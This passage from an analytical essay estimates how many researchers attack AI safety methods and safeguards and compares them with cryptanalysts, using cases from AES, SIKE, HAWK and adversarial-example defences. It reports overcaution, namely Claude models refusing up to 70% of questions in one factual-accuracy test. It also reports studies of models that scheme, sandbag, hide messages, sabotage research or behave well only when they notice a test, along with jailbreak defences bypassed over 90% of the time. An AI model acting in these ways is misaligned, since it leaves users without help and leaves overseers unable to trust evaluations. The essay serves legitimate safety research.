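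The tally also misses attackers who work elsewhere. It classes all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs as interpretability researchers, so none count as attackers, although Arb Research lists 13 safety teams there, one of which exists to attack the company's alignment methods. Redwood Research's 10 FTEs are listed under AI control, where researchers usually both attack and defend. The tally also leaves out most university researchers who break safeguards between other projects.

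Nobody has published how much time these people spend on attacks. If the other 499 FTEs on the list spent 11% of their time on attacks, which is the share of cryptography papers that are attacks, they would add about 55 FTEs and bring the total to 107, or 17%. The tally therefore supports anything from 8% to 17%, but the upper figure assumes that alignment researchers attack other people's work as often as cryptographers do.

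### An estimate from research agendas

Arb Research divided the field by subject instead of by employer. For most of its roughly 70 research agendas it gives a range of FTEs, and it lists the papers and posts under each. Twelve agendas fall under evaluations:

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Listed outputs | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various red teams | 100+ | 57 | safeguards, and some methods |
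| Deception | 30–80 | 13 | misbehaviour |
| Situational awareness (whether a model knows it is in a test) | 30–70 | 11 | misbehaviour |
| Scheming | 30–60 | 7 | misbehaviour |
| Other evaluations, such as honesty and flattery | 20–50 | 20 | misbehaviour |
| Sandbagging (doing badly in a test on purpose) | 10–50 | 9 | misbehaviour |
| Steganography (hiding messages in ordinary text) | 1–10 | 5 | misbehaviour |
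| Capability evaluations | 100+ | 34 | capability |
| Progress towards human-level AI | 10–50 | 5 | capability |
| Autonomy | 10–50 | 13 | capability |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 10–50 | 6 | capability |
| Self-replication | 10–20 | 3 | capability |

The last column is a judgement made for this comparison. Situational awareness, for instance, is an ability, but researchers care about it mainly because a model that can detect a test might behave well only during the test.

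Turning the ranges into shares requires a total. The FTE estimates, available for 63 agendas, add up to between about 1,140 and 2,870, counting every "100+" as exactly 100. Even the lower sum is far above 620, mainly because one person can appear under several agendas. The shares therefore assume that attackers and builders are counted more than once about equally often.

| What counts as an attack | FTEs | Share of FTEs | Share of about 800 outputs |
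|---|---|---|---|
| Red teams only | 100 | 3–9% | 7% |
| Red teams and tests for misbehaviour | 221–420 | 15–19% | 15% |
| All twelve agendas | 361–690 | 24–32% | 23% |

The FTE shares compare low estimates with low and high with high, so the real uncertainty is wider. Arb Research's staff spent only about two hours on each agenda. Their total also leaves out the company teams that adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. They call this work iterative alignment and put it at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". Including them would lower the widest share to 20–22% and the red-team share to 3–6%.

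Under the widest definition, the tally gives 20%, somewhat below Arb Research's 24–32%. A lower figure is expected because the tally misses evaluators inside companies and universities. If capability measurement is excluded, both methods give less than 20%, and most of that share depends on counting tests for misbehaviour.

Some of these tests count as attacks, but it is hard to tell which. If a company trains a model to be honest and an outside group catches it lying, the training has failed in some sense. But the testers often don't say which training method they are testing, and the company may never have claimed that the method prevented lying. Arb Research also records the criticism that many of the scenarios are "artificial and contrived", so a model may only be role-playing, in which case the result would not refute anything.

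### How often the target is a method

The red-team agenda does not show how much of its work concerns methods, though the titles of its outputs help a little. Only five of the 55 outputs (57 entries minus two duplicates) clearly target a type of defence that other people proposed. One is *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, whose first author, Xander Davies, leads the UK institute's red team. Two more are borderline. One of these, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tests a method that OpenAI designed, but Arb Research also lists it among OpenAI's own outputs. Most of the other titles concern the behaviour of particular models, or tools for finding bad behaviour automatically.

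On this count, 9% to 13% of red-team papers attack methods. Other attacks on methods appear under the agendas they criticise, alongside the work of the people who build them. Two agendas with many papers can serve as a sample. Sparse coding tries to split a model's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret, mostly with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Of the 61 titles that Arb Research lists for the two, four are plainly attacks, including *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Four others are borderline, among them *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

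That is 7%, or 13% with the borderline titles. The larger sample of cryptography papers from 2026, also sorted by title, gave similar figures of 6% and 15%. But the margin of error on the 7% is about 6 points, and these two agendas have probably attracted more criticism than most. Some attacks also can't be recognized from their titles, as in the cryptography sample.

As in cryptography, the people who attack proposals often build their own too. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which is a problem for the view that the features are really there in the model. With Stepan Shabalin, they also argued in a paper that a rival tool, the transcoder, works better.

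An attack share of about 10% for technical AI safety fits most of these figures, with a plausible range of 5% to 20%. It includes attacks on safeguards as well as methods. With the earlier midpoint of about 900 FTEs for the field, the number of attackers is

A = 900 × 0.10 = 90 FTEs.

The low ends of both ranges give about 30 FTEs and the high ends about 300. If half of this work concerns methods, which is a guess from the titles, only about 45 FTEs attack alignment proposals the way a cryptanalyst attacks ciphers.

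### Teams whose job is to test safety claims

Cryptography has few teams dedicated to checking other people's published schemes, because academics check them without being asked. AI safety relies more on appointed testers.

Evan Hubinger started Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team in early 2024 with two colleagues, Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid. The team's task is to show that Anthropic's alignment plans won't work, if that is true. It examines whether the routine tests that decide if a model is too dangerous to release, and the promises attached to them, would be enough, but it doesn't run those tests itself. Hubinger (2024) introduced the team's work in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* by citing a requirement for internal review in the company's updated Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. The team has since grown, but its current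 size doesn't appear to be public.

The AI Security Institute's dozen red-teamers work in three groups, described in its *Expression of Interest*. One looks for misalignment in leading models, another tests safeguards against misuse, and the third tests control measures. MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team* names Robert Kirk as acting lead of the alignment group. The groups average about four people each and cover several of the largest AI companies.

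The alignment group's work is the closest of the three to a test of training methods. In one project, AI Security Institute staff placed each of three Anthropic models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5) in a simulated AI laboratory as a research assistant and checked whether it would sabotage the work. Sabotage would have counted against Anthropic's training. But a good result applies to those models in those scenarios, and doesn't establish that the same training will work on the next model.

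METR reviews risk reports as well as measuring capabilities. In autumn 2025, Anthropic used its *Alignment Science Blog* to announce a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not fully negligible", and METR reviewed the report as an outside party. The reviewers look for steps in the company's argument that don't hold, which is closer to refereeing a proof than to breaking a cipher. METR's 31 FTEs in the tally cover all its technical work, and no separate number for the reviewers seems to be available.

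In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having evaluators from outside organisations work inside it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. These plans are still mostly unfulfilled, and neither company appears to have published how many people they will involve, so the estimates above do not include embedded evaluators.

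In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran a pilot exercise in which each company examined the other's models for signs of misalignment. Rival designers in cryptography have often examined each other's schemes, and they have an obvious motive to look hard for flaws. In the pilot, though, both companies had to agree before either could start.

### Who is independent of the designer

Anyone can attack a published cipher without asking its designer, but outsiders need a company's help to test its commercial AI model beyond what ordinary customers see. As a result, some outside testers are more independent of the company than others.

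| Testers | Known staff | Employer | What limits their independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Stress-Testing team | 3 at the start, in 2024 | Anthropic | they work for the designer |
| AI Security Institute's Red Team | about 12 in 2026 | UK government | companies choose whether to cooperate |
| METR | 31 in the whole organisation in 2025 | non-profit | reviewers depend on the company for evidence |
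| Embedded evaluators | no published number | outside organisations | terms of access, payment and publication |

Most of the stress-testing team's work would not count as an attack under the definition used for cryptography, because a scheme's own company is testing it. That seems slightly harsh, since Hubinger's team doesn't design most of the methods it tests and can see details that no outsider can, which makes it better placed than a designer to find flaws. But the team's employer sells the models, sets its budget and decides what it may publish, so it is less free than an outsider to announce the flaws it finds.

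The UK's AI Security Institute is independent in the sense that the government pays its staff, but its access is less secure. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a company could stop cooperating after a damaging result. The red team also helps companies repair what it breaks. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies told The Star. This helps the companies' customers, but when the team retests a repaired safeguard, it is partly testing its own advice.

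The institute also designs schemes. Arb Research estimates that 5 to 10 FTEs work on proving that methods such as debate would be safe given enough data and computing power, and most of the people it names for that agenda are at the institute. The only critique Arb Research lists is one that the institute's alignment team wrote about its own plan.

METR doesn't build the models it reviews. Arb Research names the Audacious Project and Open Philanthropy, neither of which is an AI company, as the funders of work on autonomy, METR's main subject. The funders of work on scheming include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Company funding doesn't prove that a tester was lenient, but a cryptographer who broke ciphers while being paid by a designer would have to disclose that.

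Publication matters as much as pay, as it does for secret codebreakers. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of finding a flaw and publishes half of what it finds. If it publishes no flaw, the earlier formula multiplies the odds that the scheme is sound by about 1.8, compared with 5.3 for the academic group that publishes 90%. These values are also invented, because no company or institute reports what share of its findings it keeps private. The UK control group says it intends to publish its research, though it first reports its tests of companies' monitors to the companies and the government.

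Embedded evaluators could improve on all of this or very little of it. If an outside body employs them and they can publish without permission, they would have the access of company staff and the freedom of outside researchers. If the company can veto their reports, they would resemble the internal stress-testing team, even with a different employer.

### Whether there are too few critics

Arb Research looked for criticism of each agenda and concluded that "technical critiques are somewhat rare". Its entries give this some support, since 22 of the 63 agendas with an FTE estimate have no critique listed. For Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a powerful system that makes predictions without pursuing goals, Arb wrote "Hard to find" and listed a few loosely related discussions.

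The same critics also appear repeatedly. Ryan Greenblatt is listed as a critic of Anthropic, attempts to build AI with formal guarantees, and a theoretical proposal about how advanced AI would behave. David Matolcsi is the only critic listed for two separate theoretical agendas. Both men work in the field, so their criticism is better informed, but if either stopped writing, several agendas would lose much of their outside attention.

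These gaps are weak evidence by themselves, since Arb Research warns that its coverage of critiques is probably "severely lacking". For example, the entry for debate lists one critique, from 2022, and leaves out Barnes and Christiano's counterexample. The researcher who complained about invented paper titles in the review found that the critique of his group's work was also invented, and its link led nowhere. The entry is now blank.

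The opposing view is that experiments on real models already expose the flaws that critics look for. When a company uses an alignment method in a product, millions of users and repeated hostile tests reveal its failures whether or not anyone writes a critique. Many of the critiques that Arb Research lists are themselves experiments. For example, the UK institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting harmful examples in a model's training data may be easier than people had believed, and Arb lists their paper as a critique of work on defending against such tampering.

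Builders can also change course because of their own experiments. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders and gave them lower priority. This is the kind of response an outside critic would want, but a count of attacks on other people's proposals excludes it because the team was studying its own approach.

The experimental view is convincing for methods that companies already use, but less so for the safety of future systems, which may behave differently in tests. Arb Research's list of critiques of red-teaming includes a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well in such an evaluation may do so only because it has noticed the test, whereas a cipher works the same way whether or not it is being tested.

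Experiments also can't test proposals that nobody has built. Of the 22 agendas without a listed critique, more than half have at most 15 FTEs, and several are purely theoretical. Written criticism is almost the only scrutiny unbuilt proposals can get, and a shortage of critics is most plausible among them. The shortage would also take few people to fix, since one full-time outside critic of an agenda with 10 researchers would bring the attack share to 9%.

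## How many people attacked particular schemes

The estimates of about 190 FTEs of attackers in academic cryptography and 90 in technical AI safety cover whole fields, and attackers aren't spread evenly across schemes. For some schemes, attackers can be counted directly from the names and dates in attack papers and contest results. These counts omit anyone who tried, failed and published nothing.

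### The AES competition

The US standards institute, NIST, cut the 15 AES candidates of 1998 to five in 1999 and chose one of them, Rijndael, in October 2000. If today's 190 FTEs of attackers had worked only on this competition and been divided equally among the 15 candidates, each candidate would have had nearly 13 FTEs.

LOKI97, Magenta and FROG were three of the weaker candidates. Vincent Rijmen and Lars Knudsen found weaknesses in LOKI97, six people broke Magenta at the conference where its designers presented it, and David Wagner, Niels Ferguson and Bruce Schneier attacked FROG. The three papers describing these attacks list 11 names but only eight different people, six of whom had designed a rival candidate. Schneier, Ferguson and Wagner worked on Twofish, Knudsen and Eli Biham on Serpent, and Rijmen on Rijndael, all of which reached the final five.

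Rival designers in the competition attacked a short list of schemes, so each scheme probably got far more scrutiny than one would expect from the size of the field in 1998.

### Rainbow and SIKE

NIST's later search for post-quantum standards, public-key methods meant to withstand quantum computers, began in 2017 with 69 accepted submissions. Today's 190 FTEs, divided evenly among them, would come to fewer than three per submission. By 2022 NIST had eliminated most of the submissions, so those remaining should have received more attention, and two of them failed that year.

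Rainbow was a signature scheme from 2005 and one of three signature finalists. Ward Beullens published new attacks on it in 2020. In its *Response to Recent Paper by Ward Beullens* (2020), the Rainbow Team accepted his attacks as sound and looked for ways to improve them. It then argued that Rainbow's parameters still met NIST's security levels once memory access was counted. Fourteen months later Beullens, working alone, published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest second-round parameters in about a weekend on a laptop. The designers had missed this attack in their own search, as Schneier's law would predict.

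At least four other outsiders had published analysis of Rainbow before then: Olivier Billet and Henri Gilbert in 2006, and Ray Perlner and Daniel Smith-Tone in 2020. This count leaves out research on the underlying equations, which also bears on Rainbow's security. Still, one person wrote both of the papers that weakened Rainbow the most.

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key, based on SIDH, a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round on 5 July 2022, and two researchers in Leuven, Castryck and Decru, broke it before the end of the month. In their preliminary paper, they recovered a key at SIKE's lowest standard security level in about an hour on a single processor core. By the time of their conference talk, they had cut this to 10 minutes, and the highest level took 3 hours and 15 minutes (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An Efficient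 Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*).

Their slides list two earlier attacks besides the generic ones. Seven people published one that worked only against unbalanced parameters, and four published one that worked only when someone reused a key. Christophe Petit co-wrote both papers, so ten people had published these partial attacks in 11 years.

The earlier estimates of 190 FTEs and 257 attack papers a year imply about 0.74 person-years of work per attack paper. At that rate, the two papers took about 1.5 person-years over 11 years, or 13% of one person's working time. The real effort was certainly greater, because others studied the generic attacks and some people must have tried and failed. But even ten times as much effort would amount to little more than one person working full-time to attack a scheme that had come close to becoming a standard.

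More people with the same training might not have helped. The decisive attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before SIDH existed, so SIKE had lacked someone who knew both subjects. Once the attack was public, others improved it quickly. In *Efficient key recovery attacks on SIDH*, Castryck credits a faster approach to Maino, Martindale, Oudompheng, Petit and Wesolowski. Martindale and Petit had worked on the earlier partial attacks.

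One can also fairly count both breaks as successes for public review, since NIST had standardised neither scheme. But Rainbow took 17 years to break and SIKE took 11, and even in a large field a prominent scheme can have very few serious attackers.

Designers outside a competition may have to ask others to analyze their schemes. In *Revised Digital Signature Scheme*, Feussner and Semaev invited cryptanalysts to examine their scheme DEFIv2 for a second time and supplied a weakened 90-bit version as a challenge. In May 2026 one person replied that he believed he had found an attack.

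### Defences against adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known case, an image classifier labels a photograph of a cat as guacamole, though the photograph looks unchanged to a person. A defence is a way to build a classifier that resists such changes. Like a cipher, it comes with a definite claim, such as that the classifier stays accurate if no pixel changes by more than a set amount.

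A few people carried out a large share of the published attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count ten defences broken in a 2017 paper, eight in a 2018 paper and thirteen in a 2020 paper. The 2018 paper claimed six complete breaks and one partial break. Two people wrote the first paper, three the second and four the third. Nicholas Carlini worked on all three, and David Wagner, who had attacked FROG two decades earlier, worked on two. In total, six people broke about 31 defences. The 2018 paper appeared before the conference where the designers were due to present the defences.

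The number of defences is far larger. Carlini and his co-authors searched almost everything posted on arXiv in ten years and found 1,652 papers that might propose one. They wrote that later analysis had shown "over thirty" published defences to be ineffective, which is about 2% of 1,652. Some of the 1,652 papers don't propose defences, and many of the rest propose variants of one method, so a single attack can cover several. Most of the 1,652 have probably had no outside attacker.

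Two obstacles help to explain this. Carlini and colleagues say the research community usually doesn't regard breaking one defence as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight or more together. The code is also often hard to run. Of 211 clearly distinct defences with public code, the researchers could reproduce only 46 after a few hours' work on each.

In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that researchers in his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress. He showed a defence from a leading security conference whose accuracy under attack fell to 5% when he changed one character in the test code. He reckoned he could tell within two days whether a defence of this kind worked, so the problem wasn't that attacks on image classifiers are hard to test.

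In his 2022 slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compared his field with cipher design. Cryptographers had arrived at AES, which he called "basically perfect", in less than six years, while his own field was still publishing defences "that are broken by undergrads" after more than six. He thought his field had made some progress, since people had learned how to evaluate a defence properly if they tried hard.

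Research on adversarial examples lacks the AES competition's common set of 15 targets and its rule that weak designs drop out. Six prolific attackers can do little about hundreds of separate defences that don't have to survive an outside attack before publication. But defending against adversarial examples may also be harder than designing a cipher, as Carlini suggested in his talk. If so, a competition would mostly have made defences fail sooner.

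The problem has since become less precisely defined. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that work on language models faces three added difficulties. A harmful answer has no formal definition, whereas a misclassified image does. An attacker may write any prompt, or even retrain the model, so nobody can list all the attacks a defence must withstand. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but that model also makes mistakes. A defence that used the same model as its filter would get a perfect score whether or not it worked.

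They also reported that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs for language models, whereas automated attacks had long been better than people against image classifiers. If so, testing a language-model defence takes more human hours than testing an image defence did. Later results are consistent with their warning about weak evaluation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 well-known defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

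### Two cases from alignment

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, held a contest on *eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief fools the cameras in a way the system understands but its human overseers don't. The problem is to train the system to report that the diamond is gone instead of describing what the cameras show. The centre's researchers approached this as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the method fails.

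The contest drew 197 proposals. The centre gave prizes to 32 and honourable mentions to 24 more, paying out $274,000, but accepted none as a full solution. Christiano and Mark Xu signed the results. If they did all the reviewing and split it evenly, each reviewed about 100 proposals, or roughly two every working day for the two months between the contest's opening and the announcement of results.

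Reviewers could go this fast because many proposals shared an idea, so one counterexample could rule out a whole group, much as one attack can break many variants of a defence. But the pace left little time for careful thought, and the two reviewers could easily have missed a sound idea in a confusing write-up. The contest also shows that proposals are easier to get than attacks. A prize fund drew nearly 200 proposals in weeks, but the number of people qualified to break them hardly changed.

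In a pilot exercise in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, while o3 did better than the Claude models on many of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but also made them less useful.

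Neither company published how much working time this took, so the case provides no figure for attackers per scheme. It does show how quickly such work goes out of date. By the time the results appeared in late August 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. By contrast, the AES cipher that people attacked in 2000 is still in use.

### Attacks found with AI models

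Carlini and his co-authors built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models could carry out such attacks themselves. A model receives a defence's paper and code and must produce altered images that defeat the defence. The test has 51 implementations of real defences and 24 simplified ones written as teaching exercises. In the March 2025 version, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best result on the real defences was 21%.

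The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the 51 defences and the strongest combination of agents broke 37%, or about 19. That is more than any of the human attack papers broke, but the comparison favours the agents because some of the defences already had published attacks. The researchers also warn that beating their version of a defence doesn't prove that its best version fails. Opus 4 dates from May 2025, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

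By mid-2026 the same thing was happening in cryptography. Four people published HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, in 2022, and its later specification had ten authors. According to it-daily's *AI model cracks encryption schemes*, NIST advanced nine candidates, including HAWK, to the third round of a further signature competition in May 2026. If all 190 FTEs of attackers had worked only on those nine, split evenly, HAWK would have had about 21.

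The public record has far fewer. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that on 25 June four researchers, including Cong Ling, conjectured that an attack could recover HAWK's keys in polynomial time, so larger keys would give little protection. The conjecture relied on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen, a cryptographer in Finland, spent about 48 hours trying to implement the attack with AI models, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. The trials pointed to one assumption as the likely fault, because the method worked in 17 of 2,467 attempts at a toy size and in none of 51 attempts at double that size.

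On 28 July two Anthropic researchers published a different attack, found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing charges, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The person running the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't a specialist in lattices, the mathematics behind HAWK. The attack reduced the expected work to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small challenge version, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Larger keys were still impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its claimed security, which removed much of its appeal.

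A company's report on its own product deserves some suspicion, and The Hacker News (2026) at first found no independent reproduction. The HAWK team then confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July. The next day, Ling wrote to NIST's forum that AI had outpaced his group twice, once in finding an attack and once in finding the mistake in the group's own attack.

According to Saarinen, the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients of Anthropic's attack. As with SIKE, the ingredients were available, but nobody had combined them. A few more human specialists with time to spare would probably have found the attack too.

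Anthropic also used the model to speed up an attack on a weakened version of AES, with 7 rounds instead of 10, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody could carry it out, and the full cipher is unaffected. Matthew Green, in his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), considered the HAWK and AES results very different in quality. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), Schneier called the work early but "definitely something to watch".

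Others are getting results with models that anyone can buy. Saarinen's experiments with AI produced an attack on small versions of the McEliece encryption scheme that a research institute had set as challenges. When the challenge closed in May 2024, the highest-rated puzzle anyone had solved was rated 83 on the institute's difficulty scale. Saarinen solved one rated 252 on a laptop in just over six minutes. The scale measures brute-force effort. His method works only for certain parameters, so it does not break the version of McEliece meant for real use.

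### The cases side by side

The table counts people, not FTEs, and the third column includes only those who published or signed something.

| Case | Schemes | Attackers | Time to the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOKI97, Magenta and FROG | 3 of the 15 AES candidates | 8 | under a year | none reached the final five |
| Rainbow | 1 | 1, after at least 4 others | 17 years | NIST did not select it |
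| SIKE | 1 | 2, after 10 others | 11 years from SIDH | its designers declared it insecure |
| Adversarial-example defences, 2017–2020 | about 31 | 6 | a few months for the 2018 group | most lost the protection they claimed |
| Latent-knowledge contest | 197 | 2 signed the results | about 2 months | 32 prizes, no full solution |
| OpenAI and Anthropic cross-test | 6 models | no published number | one summer | faults in both companies' models |
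| HAWK | 1 | 2 using Claude, after 4 others | 3 years and 7 months | its designers withdrew it |

In cryptography, 12 named people attacked SIKE, while the alignment contest had about one reviewer for every 100 proposals. These are extreme cases, and most contest entries were far less developed than SIKE. But the number of attackers per scheme varies so much within each field that the ratio between the fields' totals predicts very little about any one scheme.

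### Whether headcount still measures attack effort

Headcount is a poorer measure of the work of finding attacks than it was a few years ago. One non-specialist with $100,000 of computing found a better attack on HAWK than the field had published in three and a half years. At that price, similar attempts on all nine third-round candidates would have cost about $900,000, though it is unknown whether they would have found anything else. Anthropic also reports progress against reduced versions of two more ciphers, LEA and Serpent, and small gains on several other designs. Like human cryptanalysts, it doesn't report how many targets the model made no progress on.

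Checking an attack still takes people's time. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by choosing a random key and seeing whether the program recovers it. The AES attack takes too much computation to run, so two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct, though the model had found it in a week. Two people for a month is about a sixth of an FTE. At that rate, academic cryptography's 190 FTEs of attackers could check about 1,100 such results a year if they did nothing else, which is roughly four times the number of attack papers posted on ePrint in 2025. Specialists would be faster than Anthropic's staff, who were not cryptographers, but AI models could also produce claims much faster than people write papers.

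On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers, one of which describes a quantum attack on two of NIST's new standards. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that a new panel of cryptographers saw the results in advance and found no practical danger, because the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The other three papers support the security of this kind of encryption. Software had verified the formal proofs, but only AI models had compared the formal statements with what the papers claim, and no independent mathematician had checked the proofs.

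Alignment should benefit less from automated attackers, at least at first. *AutoAdvExBench* works because a program can count how many images a classifier gets wrong, and the HAWK attack was convincing because it recovered keys. No similar test can settle whether a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge would fail in some future system. A model could write a thousand counterexamples to such a proposal in a day, but a person would still have to decide which were valid.
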